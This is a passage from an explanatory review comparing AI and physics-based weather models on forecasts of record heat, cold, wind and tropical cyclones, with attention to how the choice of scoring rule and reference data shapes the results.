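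HRES had the largest error when forecasts were scored against ERA5 and the smallest when they were scored against the operational analysis, while the AI models' errors hardly changed. The reversal is not specific to extremes, because switching from ERA5 to the operational analysis also reduced HRES's error over all cases, from 1.60 to 0.96 °C. HRES belongs to the same forecasting system as the operational analysis, whereas the AI versions in this test were trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it, so each had an advantage when scored against its own dataset. For wind records, HRES had the smallest error against both datasets.

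Some testers score each model against the dataset it starts from, to avoid penalising it for differences between datasets. Zhang and colleagues did this in their main analysis, using ERA5 for the AI models and the operational analysis for HRES. However, the models are then tested on different sets of record-breaking events. They therefore also took versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to the operational analysis and scored them against it, and HRES still performed better.

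Forecasts can instead be tested against station readings, and Messori and colleagues recommend a reference independent of all the models. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations, each paired with the nearest land grid cell within 30 km, and the AI ensembles still outperformed IFS-ENS. But stations are unevenly spread, and a thermometer measures one spot while a forecast gives an average for a grid cell. The readings are also not fully independent here, since both ERA5 and the operational analysis had already used readings from these stations.

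### Why squared error leads to an average

For a forecast $x$ and an uncertain outcome $Y$, the expected squared error, which most single-forecast AI models learn to minimise, has two parts:

$$E[(x-Y)^2]=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+(x-E[Y])^2$$

The first part is the uncertainty of the weather, which the forecast cannot change. The second is zero only if $x$ equals the conditional mean $E[Y]$, the average of all outcomes possible given what the model knows. Minimising absolute error gives the median instead, as Gneiting explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). He concludes that anyone who asks for a single forecast should say in advance either how it will be scored or which quantity they want, such as the mean.

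A perfect forecast of the mean still falls short whenever the outcome is extreme. Suppose that on many summer days the possible maximum temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The ideal forecast under squared error is 38 °C on each of them. For outcomes above a threshold $t$, the average shortfall is

$$E[Y\mid Y>t]-\mu=\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)},\qquad a=\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

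where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $\varphi(a)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$, and $\Phi(a)$ is the probability below it. With a threshold of 40 °C, $a$ is 1 and the shortfall is 2 × 0.242 / 0.1587, or 3.05 °C.

| Days selected | Share of all days | Average outcome | Shortfall of the 38 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 15.9% | 41.05 °C | 3.05 °C |
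| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.75 °C | 4.75 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.57 °C | 6.57 °C |

On the 84% of days that stay at or below 40 °C, the same forecast is too warm by 0.58 °C on average, and over all days the errors average to zero. The forecaster in this example can predict any temperature, so if the weather pattern implied a mean of 45 °C, the forecast would be 45 °C.

Zhang and colleagues found that the further an event exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it, and they interpreted this as a limited ability to extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for a fixed state of knowledge, the shortfall of an ideal mean forecast never shrinks as the threshold rises. The observed pattern therefore does not establish whether the models can extrapolate, since it could come from an ideal forecast or from a model with a real ceiling. Telling the two apart from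 the shortfall alone would require knowing how uncertain the weather really was in each case. Real data also mix many places and weather situations, so the observed curve may not rise as smoothly as the one in the example.

HRES predicts one possible course of the weather, whereas an AI forecast of the mean is smoothed towards an average. Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing the two confuses differences in forecast type with differences in quality.

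This explains why AI forecasts cross record thresholds too rarely, but it does not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on observed records. Suppose a second forecaster picks one value at random from the true bell curve each day. This forecaster predicts more than 40 °C on 16% of days, the right frequency, but not necessarily on the right days. On the days that do pass 40 °C, the expected squared error is 14.1, compared with 10.1 for the constant forecast of 38 °C, because the random scatter adds error. A realistic single run therefore does not automatically have a smaller squared error, even on extreme days.

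HRES must have had some other advantage, such as more accurate starting conditions, a tendency to forecast higher temperatures, or a reference dataset that favors it. Consistent with this, Wessel and colleagues found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the IFS-ENS average for more than 80% of the heat records observed in 2022. A randomly chosen member of a well-behaved ensemble would do so about half the time. HRES also had a finer grid than the ensemble at that time.

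### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts only on the extremes that occurred gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). They observe that the public often judges forecasts only after a disaster, particularly one that forecasters failed to predict, which makes always predicting calamity a worthwhile strategy.

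Suppose each of 100 days has a 10% chance of a record. An honest forecaster gives 10% every day and an alarmist gives 90%. The penalty for each forecast is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise.

| Forecaster | Average penalty on the 10 record days | Average penalty on all 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (10%) | 0.81 | 0.09 |
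| Alarmist (90%) | 0.01 | 0.73 |

The alarmist would score far better on a test of the record days alone. Likewise, in the earlier temperature example, a forecaster tested only on days above 40 °C would score best by predicting 41.05 °C every day, although 84% of days stay at or below 40 °C.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that sorting forecasts by what happened afterwards biases the test even when no one cheats, and makes calibrated forecasts look too mild. Among competing models, the bias favours whichever one forecasts extremes most often, regardless of why it does so.

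A model's errors on observed record-breaking events are still worth reporting because they show how far its forecasts would have fallen short in the events that mattered most. But they are a poor basis for choosing between models, because they cannot show how many false alarms came with a model's successes.

### Scores that keep every case

A tester can avoid the dilemma by fixing the threshold in advance and scoring every case, including those without a record. The Brier score does this for the occurrence of an event:

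$$\text{BS}=(p-o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability that the record will be broken, and $o$ is 1 if it is broken and 0 if not. The formula gives the penalty in the table above. For an ensemble, $p$ is the share of members that break the record, and testers usually apply a small correction to make ensembles of different sizes comparable.

The Brier score ignores how far the record was broken. For that, testers use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

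$$\text{twCRPS}=\int_{u}^{\infty}\big[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big]^2\,dz$$

In this formula, $u$ is the record, $y$ is the outcome and $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$. The term $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome was no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise. The formula squares the difference between $F(z)$ and this term at each temperature above the record, then adds up the results. The ordinary CRPS does the same over all temperatures. Both scores are proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

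Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the scores with a bell-curve forecast that has a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, where the old record is 40 °C. The forecast probability of a new record is 84%. The formulas give these values, with lower ones better:

| Outcome | Brier score | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 41 °C (new record) | 0.03 | 0.23 °C |
| 43 °C (new record) | 0.03 | 1.45 °C |
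| 38 °C (no record) | 0.71 | 0.60 °C |

The Brier score is the same for both records because the forecast gave the same probability of a record in each case. The threshold-weighted CRPS is much worse at 43 °C because the forecast gave only about a 2% chance of reaching that temperature. If no record is set, both scores penalise the false alarm, and each score's penalty is the same for any temperature up to 40 °C.

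A drawback of scoring all cases is that a model can improve its average mainly by giving lower probabilities on days without a record, which make up nearly all cases. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage over IFS-ENS on heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is useful to a warning service, but it doesn't mean the model forecasts the dangerous days better.

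Most studies report these scores as skill, the percentage improvement over a reference forecast. The usual reference is past climate, but a forecast based only on past values assigns zero probability to a new record. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore measure skill against IFS-ENS. With this reference, an AI model's skill on record heat can rise because IFS-ENS gets worse, even if the AI forecasts don't improve.

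### Turning single forecasts into probabilities

Proper scores for probabilities suit ensembles, but GraphCast and HRES each give a single value. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025), Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues proposed converting every model's single forecasts into probabilities in the same way and scoring those. The resulting score is called the potential CRPS. *Towards Fair Comparisons* extended it to extremes by scoring only values beyond a threshold.

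The conversion uses the model's own forecasts and the outcomes that followed. For one place, variable and lead time, the tester sorts the year's 702 forecasts from lowest to highest. An algorithm then finds the set of probability distributions with the lowest average CRPS, under the condition that a higher forecast never leads to lower probabilities of high values. The tester doesn't have to choose any settings.

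This conversion removes the penalty for predicting averages. Suppose a model forecasts 38 °C on only ten days, and the temperature reaches 41 to 43 °C on all of them. An alert set at 40 °C on the raw forecast would have missed all ten days. But the conversion turns "38 °C" into a forecast of 41 to 43 °C, so the model scores well. The potential CRPS therefore measures how well a model separates dangerous days from ordinary ones, regardless of the temperatures it forecasts.

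In the 2020 test, GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records in pressure, temperature, wind and rainfall at every lead time from one to ten days when ERA5 was the reference. An adapted GraphCast also generally beat HRES when the operational analysis was the reference, but its extra training used data from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year. Few of the differences were statistically significant at individual locations. In about 97% of combinations of place, variable and lead time, no model was significantly better than all the others for values above the 99th percentile.

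The main limitation, signaled by the word "potential", is that the algorithm learns the conversion from the same days it is scored on, so the conversion already reflects the fact that those 38 °C forecasts preceded 41 °C or more. A real service has to learn the conversion from earlier years. *Towards Fair Comparisons* tried this with Pangu-Weather and HRES, using 2018 and 2019 to learn the conversion and 2020 to test it. For values above the 99th percentile or below the 1st, the models' ranking stayed largely the same, but using separate years worsened the scores by more than the difference between the models.

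The method failed completely for record-breaking events. It can assign probability only to values in the data it learned from, and those data came from the archive that defined the records. It therefore gave every new record a probability of zero, and both models got exactly the same score. The potential CRPS can show that a forecast contains useful information about unprecedented events, but this way of converting forecasts into probabilities cannot use that information in advance.

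### The same forecasts under different scores

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the score and kept the forecasts, events and reference data the same. Zhongwei Zhang, one of the four researchers, was also lead author of the study that favoured physics-based models. They compared HRES with versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora adapted to the operational analysis. All four models started from that analysis, which also served as the reference. The test covered 708 start times in 2022, lead times of one to ten days, and monthly records of heat, cold and wind over land, relative to a baseline of ERA5 data for 1979–2017.

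Three of their scores focus on extremes. One is the potential CRPS beyond the record. The other two are versions of squared error: the first is the error on observed records only, and the second, the threshold-weighted squared error, covers all cases but counts only the part of the error beyond the record. With a record of 40 °C, two errors of equal size receive very different penalties:

| | Forecast | Outcome | Ordinary squared error | Observed records only | Threshold-weighted |
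|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 39 °C | 41 °C | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| False alarm | 41 °C | 39 °C | 4 | Not counted | 3 |

When the evaluation covered only observed records, HRES generally had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind at every lead time, which reproduces the main finding of Zhang and colleagues. Under the threshold-weighted squared error, HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best. Under the potential CRPS, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. Aurora and GraphCast beat it for cold records at medium and long lead times, and the differences for wind shrank as lead time grew.

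Each model's results per 100 heat records that occurred over land, across all lead times, show why. The last two columns show how much of each model's threshold-weighted error came from misses and from false alarms; the rest came from hits.

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of error from misses | Share of error from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 | 7% | 86% |
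| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 | 60% | 31% |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 | 28% | 59% |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 | 58% | 19% |

HRES caught about twice as many heat records as Aurora but gave nine times as many false alarms. The AI models learned to predict a mean or a median, so their forecasts seldom exceed a record unless the evidence for one is strong. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which often includes a record in a place where none occurs. A test that uses only observed records leaves out nearly all of HRES's worst errors, while the threshold-weighted score gives them extra weight.

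That extra weight accounts for much of HRES's poor result. For cold records, HRES had about 43 false alarms and 49 misses per 100 records, yet false alarms made up 65% of its error and misses only 19%. For heat over land, GraphCast is an exception among the AI models because most of its error came from false alarms, even though it had more than twice as many misses.

Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted error into two parts. One measures how well the forecasts distinguish more extreme outcomes from less extreme ones, and the other measures how far the forecast values are from the average outcome after such a forecast. The models distinguished outcomes about equally well, except for Pangu-Weather, which was consistently the least informative. Most of the difference between HRES and the AI models was in how close their values were to the average outcome. HRES is not designed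 to predict that average, so this part of the error puts it at a disadvantage, just as testing only on observed records puts the AI models at a disadvantage.

The results also depend on the area covered. With the oceans and Antarctica included, HRES forecast 36 heat records for every 100 that occurred, compared with 152 over land, and Aurora beat it even on observed heat records. The study covers a single year, and Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that their reference data slightly favour HRES. Their confidence intervals were also calculated as if scores for neighbouring places and times were independent, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

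They leave open whether any score is suitable for comparing single forecasts of extremes. For a warning service, the raw numbers of misses and false alarms are more useful than any of the three scores, because the service can decide for itself how much each kind of error matters. If a missed heatwave is far worse than an unnecessary alert, a score that penalises false alarms three times as much as misses gives the larger penalty to the less serious error.

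## Forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

AI models that give a single forecast tend to underestimate record heat, cold and wind. AI ensembles do better, and in tests on the weather of 2022 they beat the physics-based IFS-ENS on heat and cold records, though their results for wind were mixed. Researchers disagree about why the single forecasts fall short and how much can be concluded from one year of good ensemble results.

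### Single forecasts in 2018 and 2020

The main evidence against AI models comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took the most extreme ERA5 values of 1979–2017 for each calendar month in each of 244,450 land grid cells, then searched 2020 for values beyond them. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, spread from the tropics to the high latitudes.

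Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather predicted wind better than HRES, and GraphCast and FuXi also predicted temperature better at most lead times. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the smallest typical error at almost every lead time up to ten days. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five.

The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event beat the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the local maximum. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and it only slightly underestimated the largest heat and wind records. The AI models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number, or slightly too many for heat at short lead times.

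Zhang and colleagues anticipated several objections and tested them:

| Possible weakness | Check |
|---|---|
| 2020 may have been unusual | Repeated the test for 2018, when El Niño conditions were different |
| One hot spell can count many times | Kept only the largest excess over the record in each month and grid cell |
| Calendar months are an arbitrary unit | Used a moving 31-day window, which left 90,471 heat and 18,054 cold records |
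| HRES may catch more records just by exaggerating | Shifted the forecasts up and down, then compared false alarms at an equal share of records caught |
| Testing on observed records rewards exaggeration | Selected cases where HRES and an adapted GraphCast had both forecast a record |

HRES outperformed the AI models in every check. The comparison of false alarms is the most persuasive, because a model cannot do well in it simply by forecasting records more often. The pattern across lead times also counts against the AI models. They trailed HRES most in the first day or two, when there is little uncertainty to average over and a forecast of the average should fall only a little short.

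The reference data may account for much of that early gap. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored each model against its own dataset, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 test with the same reference for every model. With ERA5 as the reference, 74% of the heat records that GraphCast forecast two days ahead came true, and it forecast 34% of the records that occurred. The figures for HRES were 35% and 25%. With the operational analysis as the reference, HRES did better on both measures, with 44% and 68% against GraphCast's 40% and 40%. When both models forecast a heat record, GraphCast had smaller errors against ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors against the operational analysis.

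The GraphCast version adapted to the operational analysis avoids most of this problem, and HRES still had smaller errors on records. But that version's extra training data included 2020, the test year. It underestimated that year's records even though it had been trained on them, which is some evidence against the view that it failed because the events were new to it. This evidence is not decisive, because a few extreme days have little influence on training.

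FuXi's forecasts also seem to be limited more by averaging than by a fixed ceiling, which would apply at every lead time. In the rerun by Van Velthoven and colleagues, FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records over land two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, while HRES forecast 4,438 and 4,681, respectively. Averaging explains Pangu-Weather's results less well, because its count stayed low and roughly constant (1,344 and 1,452).

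Whatever the cause, a warning service that compares uncorrected temperatures from one of these models with a threshold near the local record will miss many of the worst days. This test cannot establish whether AI models in general have a ceiling.

Erich Fischer, who co-wrote the study, called it a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models "too quickly", as Tandon (2026) reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. In the same article, Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, described the three AI models as an "older generation". At a conference in May, Zhang and colleagues presented the result as one about deterministic models and said they were evaluating probabilistic ones. In their paper, they had predicted that AI ensembles would probably have similar trouble, because they learn from the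 same historical data.

### AI ensembles in 2022

Two studies from October 2026 tested that prediction. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared heat forecasts over land, up to five days ahead, from IFS-ENS, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast. Because weather services seldom issue raw model output, the study also included a version of IFS-ENS with its average and spread statistically corrected using the forecasts of 2018 and 2019.

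| | IFS-ENS | Corrected IFS-ENS | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Baseline | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Heat records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the second row cover lead times from half a day to five days. Over these lead times, raw IFS-ENS often had no member as hot as the record that followed. The AI ensembles had a slightly better chance of including an extreme value because they had more members (64 for WeatherNext 2 and 56 for GenCast, against 50 for raw IFS-ENS). But ensemble size cannot be the main reason they missed fewer records, since the corrected IFS-ENS missed about as few with only 51 members. The corrected IFS-ENS forecast records too often, however, so the AI ensembles still had clearly better Brier scores.

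The AI ensembles' improvement over IFS-ENS fell from about 30% half a day ahead to 14–18% after five days, but it did not fall as events became rarer. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's improvement was 23% for temperatures above the 90th percentile and 24% for records, while GenCast's rose from 16% to 21%. If a model could not forecast beyond past extremes, its improvement should shrink as the threshold approaches the record.

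The advantage varied by region. WeatherNext 2's improvement reached 31–32% in Asia but was 9–12% for records in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, where GenCast was only 1–2% better than IFS-ENS.

Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further beyond the record and also tested forecasts of cold and wind. They tested WeatherNext 2 and three other AI ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast. The table shows the range of improvement over IFS-ENS in threshold-weighted CRPS across the four AI ensembles, with ERA5 as the reference.

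| Lead time | Threshold | Heat | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | The old record | 18–34% | 34–41% |
| 2 days | Two standard deviations beyond it | 55–62% | 20–42% |
| 10 days | The old record | 2–10% | 9–17% |
| 10 days | Two standard deviations beyond it | 26–46% | −4% for U-Cast, positive for the others |

The most striking result in favour of AI models is in the heat column, where their advantage grows with the margin by which a record is broken. Part of that growth arises because IFS-ENS far too often forecast that heat records would be broken by very large margins.

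### How far the 2022 results can be trusted

The two October studies both cover 2022, use IFS-ENS as the baseline and include WeatherNext 2, so they do not independently confirm each other. If that year's heatwaves happened to suit these models, both studies would share the resulting error. Wessel and colleagues also note that ECMWF has since given IFS-ENS a finer grid, so the current version may do better than the one they tested.

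Their definition of a record favors WeatherNext 2. They compared 2022 temperatures with the maximum for 1979–2017, but Google had trained the model on data through 2021. If a city's old record was 38 °C and it reached 40 °C in 2019, a reading of 39 °C in 2022 would count as a record even though the model had seen a higher value there. When Van Velthoven and colleagues counted only values beyond the maximum for 1979–2021, WeatherNext 2 still beat IFS-ENS on heat records by 21% two days ahead. The other three AI ensembles were trained on data ending in 2018 or 2019, so every record in that test also exceeded the local values in their training data.

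There is little evidence on events far beyond the old records. On land, 610 cases exceeded the old heat record by more than one standard deviation, but only 28 exceeded it by more than two. An improvement of 55–62% at the two-deviation threshold comes almost entirely from days without such an event.

Avoided false alarms also accounted for nearly all of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the heat record itself, and for 54–58% of the other three models' improvement. On the heat records that did occur, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than IFS-ENS's two days ahead, and 18% worse on the 28 deepest cases. Wessel and colleagues found the opposite when they used the operational analysis as their reference. The AI ensemble means missed the observed records by 1.4–2.9 °C, compared with 2.8–4.1 °C for IFS-ENS.

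Record cold provides better evidence of skill on events that happened. For the 203 cases more than two standard deviations below the old cold record, WeatherNext 2's average penalty for forecasts made two days ahead was 0.38 °C, about half that of IFS-ENS (0.74 °C). All four AI ensembles did better than IFS-ENS on these cases. However, the cases may come from only a few cold-air outbreaks.

The choice of reference data again changes the ranking. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference instead, IFS-ENS overtook both AI ensembles on the Brier score for records three days ahead, though not three and a half days ahead. By contrast, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the three models trained only on ERA5 generally lost their advantage at the heat-record threshold when the operational analysis became the reference, but mostly regained it for temperatures further beyond the record.

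Checking forecasts against weather station readings avoids this circularity. Using these readings, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead, while GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. This is the best evidence that the AI ensembles' advantage is real, but 50–52% of station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for IFS-ENS. Part of the shortfall reflects the difference between a grid-cell average and a reading at a single station, which a service that warns a particular town would need to correct.

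Messori and colleagues, however, concluded in a November 2026 review that physics-based models still forecast records better than AI models. Only a handful of the 73 studies they reviewed address records, and almost all of those tested deterministic models. They excluded preprints from the formal review, so the October results did not count towards this conclusion. The conclusion is fair for single forecasts, but the review does not settle whether physics-based ensembles also forecast records better than AI ensembles.

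### Wind is harder

The case for AI models is weakest for wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that, at the record threshold two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen improved on IFS-ENS by 19% and U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 each improved on it by 16%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were each about 5% worse than IFS-ENS. WeatherNext 2 was 21% worse on the Brier score because it forecast such winds too often. Only ArchesWeatherGen outperformed IFS-ENS at every threshold and lead time.

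GenCast-mini's poor result may not apply to the full GenCast model. GenCast-mini runs on a 1° grid, four times as coarse as the full model's, and Van Velthoven and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

Among single forecasts, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on observed wind records at five and ten days ahead, as well as at two. This was true regardless of which dataset was used to define the records and which was used to measure the errors. The choice of reference data is therefore unlikely to explain the AI models' larger wind-speed errors, although testing only on observed records still puts them at a disadvantage.

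A plausible reason is that the strongest winds cover small areas, whereas temperature varies smoothly over hundreds of kilometres. A storm's peak winds may occupy a band so narrow that a small error in position misses it, and averaging over possible positions then lowers the forecast peak. Messori and colleagues report that Bris, an AI model with a finer grid over the Nordic region, missed the strongest winds near the centre of the storm Poly, while the regional physics-based model MEPS did better.

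None of the global tests covers gusts, which cause much of the damage in a windstorm. They score forecasts of wind speed at fixed times. The October study also used a 1.5° grid, with points about 170 km apart at the equator, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can give reliable warnings for a single bridge or power line.

### Five individual events

**Pacific Northwest, June 2021.** Temperatures reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 °C above Canada's previous national record, and more than 1,400 people died. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet. At the peak of the heatwave, HRES had smaller errors across the region for lead times up to six and a half days, although the AI models were better in the ordinary summer of 2022. Beyond a week, errors rose to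 as much as twice the ordinary level for HRES and three times or more for the AI models. When the heatwave ended in early July, HRES did worse than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) later tested the same heatwave in *Extreme Weather Bench*, a public set of test cases that uses station readings where possible, and got a different ranking. AIFS predicted the event's highest temperature better than HRES at every lead time, but GraphCast and Pangu-Weather did not. No AI model beat HRES on the overnight low. They acknowledge that some recent AI models train on the whole ERA5 archive. If AIFS is one of them, its training data included the 2021 heatwave.

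On 19 July 2022, during the heatwave that brought the United Kingdom its first 40 °C, temperatures in London, Paris and Brussels all exceeded their 1979–2017 records. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI ensembles and IFS-ENS gave similar forecasts for London four and a half days ahead. IFS-ENS then converged on temperatures that were too low, and its hottest member was below the observed value three and a half days, 36 hours and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. For Brussels, the AI forecasts were too hot at first but later improved, while IFS-ENS was too cool throughout. All the ensembles captured the heat in Paris.

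Whether a record lies above every ensemble member matters for warnings. In the London case, a service that issued alerts on a 10% chance of that temperature would have had no reason to act on raw IFS-ENS in the last day and a half. One heatwave cannot establish a general advantage, and this one comes from the same year as the global scores, but there is similar evidence from another year. In a study cited by Messori and colleagues, an AI ensemble called GenEPS gave better probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble for the record heat in northern China in June 2023, though both ensembles' averages were too cool in the northeast.

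**South Asia, April 2023.** The danger came from heat and humidity together. Pasche and colleagues tested forecasts of the heat index, which combines the two into a measure of how hot the air feels. None of the AI models predicted surface humidity, so the researchers instead used humidity at the 1,000 hPa pressure level, which is close to the ground. They had to drop FourCastNet because its lowest humidity level was about 1.5 km up. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather underestimated the heat index over Bangladesh, where the danger was greatest, by more than HRES did. Both models forecast air that was too dry there, particularly Pangu-Weather. Surface humidity also differed considerably between ERA5 and the operational analysis, so the size of the errors is uncertain.

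A winter storm in February 2021 caused power cuts and burst pipes across Texas. In College Station, a badly affected city, Pasche and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather predicted the wind chill much better than HRES, although every model was too warm at the coldest point. FourCastNet's long-range forecasts were sometimes more than 40 °C too warm. The GraphCast and Pangu-Weather results agree with the good scores of AI ensembles on cold, but FourCastNet's errors show that AI models can differ more from one another than from HRES.

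**US High Plains, December 2022.** The US National Weather Service (2022) recorded a temperature drop of more than 22 °C in under an hour as an Arctic front crossed Wyoming and Nebraska on 21 December. By the next morning, most of the area was between −26 and −34 °C. Schumacher and colleagues, as summarised by Messori and colleagues, found that three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's position better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models smoothed out the sudden drop in temperature. High-resolution physics-based models produced a sharp front, though it was still weaker than the real one.

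Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually move, which would explain both the good timing and the missing intensity. A farmer or road authority would have got a better arrival time from the AI forecast, but a better idea of how suddenly conditions would change from the physics-based one.

### What heat-health warnings need

A heat-health warning concerns strain on the human body, which depends on more than air temperature at a fixed hour. Humidity matters because sweat evaporates more slowly in moist air. The two October studies did not test humidity, and the South Asian case shows that a model can forecast air that is too dry where people are most at risk. Messori and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence from milder conditions, a study in which AI forecasts of heat stress beat the American GFS model in southern South America up to three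 days ahead.

McGovern and colleagues point out that warm nights add to the danger because people cannot cool down and recover. The AI models' advantage appears to be smaller at night. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, three-day forecasts were valid at midnight UTC, when it is night over most land, and three-and-a-half-day forecasts were valid at noon. The improvement against station records was about twice as large at noon, though a reading at midnight UTC is not the night's minimum. Together with the overnight low in the Pacific Northwest, this suggests that a service should check night temperatures separately before relying on an AI model for them.

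Pasche and colleagues note that models with six-hour steps can also miss the hottest part of the day, and with it the daily maximum. The global tests used only midnight and noon UTC, which are about 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. in eastern Australia. Zhang and colleagues found more records in Australia, South America and Southeast Asia when they used 06 and 18 UTC instead. HRES remained ahead at those hours, but neither October study tested ensembles then.

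Many of the monthly records in these tests would not warrant a health warning, because an unusually mild January day can count as record heat. Wessel and colleagues report that their results hold in individual seasons, but they did not select for temperatures that harm people.

The tests also score each forecast time separately, but harm builds up over several days. Suppose an ensemble gives each of the next five days an 80% chance of dangerous heat. If the days were independent, the chance of five dangerous days in a row would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the same members were hot on all five days, it would be 80%. The daily probabilities are the same in both cases, so the Brier score and the CRPS for individual days would be the same too. Because each ensemble member is a continuous sequence of weather, a service can count how many members stay above the threshold for five days and compare those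 counts with past heatwaves. Neither October study scored forecasts of duration in this way.

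## Forecasts of tropical cyclones and extreme rainfall

AI models now forecast a tropical cyclone's path better than most physics-based models, but many greatly underestimate its strength. They also often predict heavy rain in the right place but too little of it. Much of this error comes from coarse training data and blurring in the forecasts, which affect ordinary storms as well as record-breaking ones.

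### Why a model can place a storm well but miss its strength

A cyclone's track depends mainly on the surrounding winds that carry it. These extend over hundreds or thousands of kilometres, so even a coarse grid captures them. But the storm's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye. As Hurricane Melissa intensified in October 2025, aircraft found an eye 19 km wide, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026). ERA5's grid boxes are about 31 km across, so the whole eye would fit inside one.

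AI models learn from a weakened version of strong cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ERA5 reanalysis used to train them underestimates cyclones' maximum winds, so even a perfect imitation of it would be too weak. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weak winds in AIFS Single's forecasts to a grid that is too coarse for the storm's core and to training the model to produce a single forecast, which blurs the core further. Across 70 storms in 2025, the model's peak wind forecasts were off by 54 km/h on average, almost entirely because they were too low.

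Operational AI models, unlike the FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones, have learned from many such storms, but their training data blurs them. Underestimating the intensity of a Category 5 storm is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a model cannot go beyond its training data.

### Cyclone forecasts in the 2025 and 2026 seasons

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific and checks them after each season. Its forecasters first used AI models in real time in 2025, and Google DeepMind's was the most successful. That model uses the same method as WeatherNext 2, according to *New Publication* (2026), a summary from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University. It was also trained on about 45 years of cyclone records, the Miami television station Local 10 reported in *This hurricane season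 two forecast models stand out* (2025).

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the official forecasts with the main models on identical sets of cases. Most models finish too late for the official forecast, so NHC takes each one's previous run and adjusts it to the storm's latest position and strength. The average errors for the Atlantic in 2025 were as follows:

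| Forecast | Track, 3 days ahead | Track, 5 days ahead | Peak wind, 3 days ahead | Peak wind, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official NHC forecast | 151 km | 312 km | 27 km/h | 38 km/h |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 123 km | 321 km | 27 km/h | 41 km/h |
| ECMWF (physics-based, global) | 190 km | 323 km | 55 km/h | 65 km/h |
| GFS (physics-based, global) | 238 km | 671 km | 48 km/h | 60 km/h |
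| HAFS-A (physics-based, regional) | 198 km | 334 km | 30 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Simple baseline from past storms | 544 km | 794 km | 57 km/h | 69 km/h |

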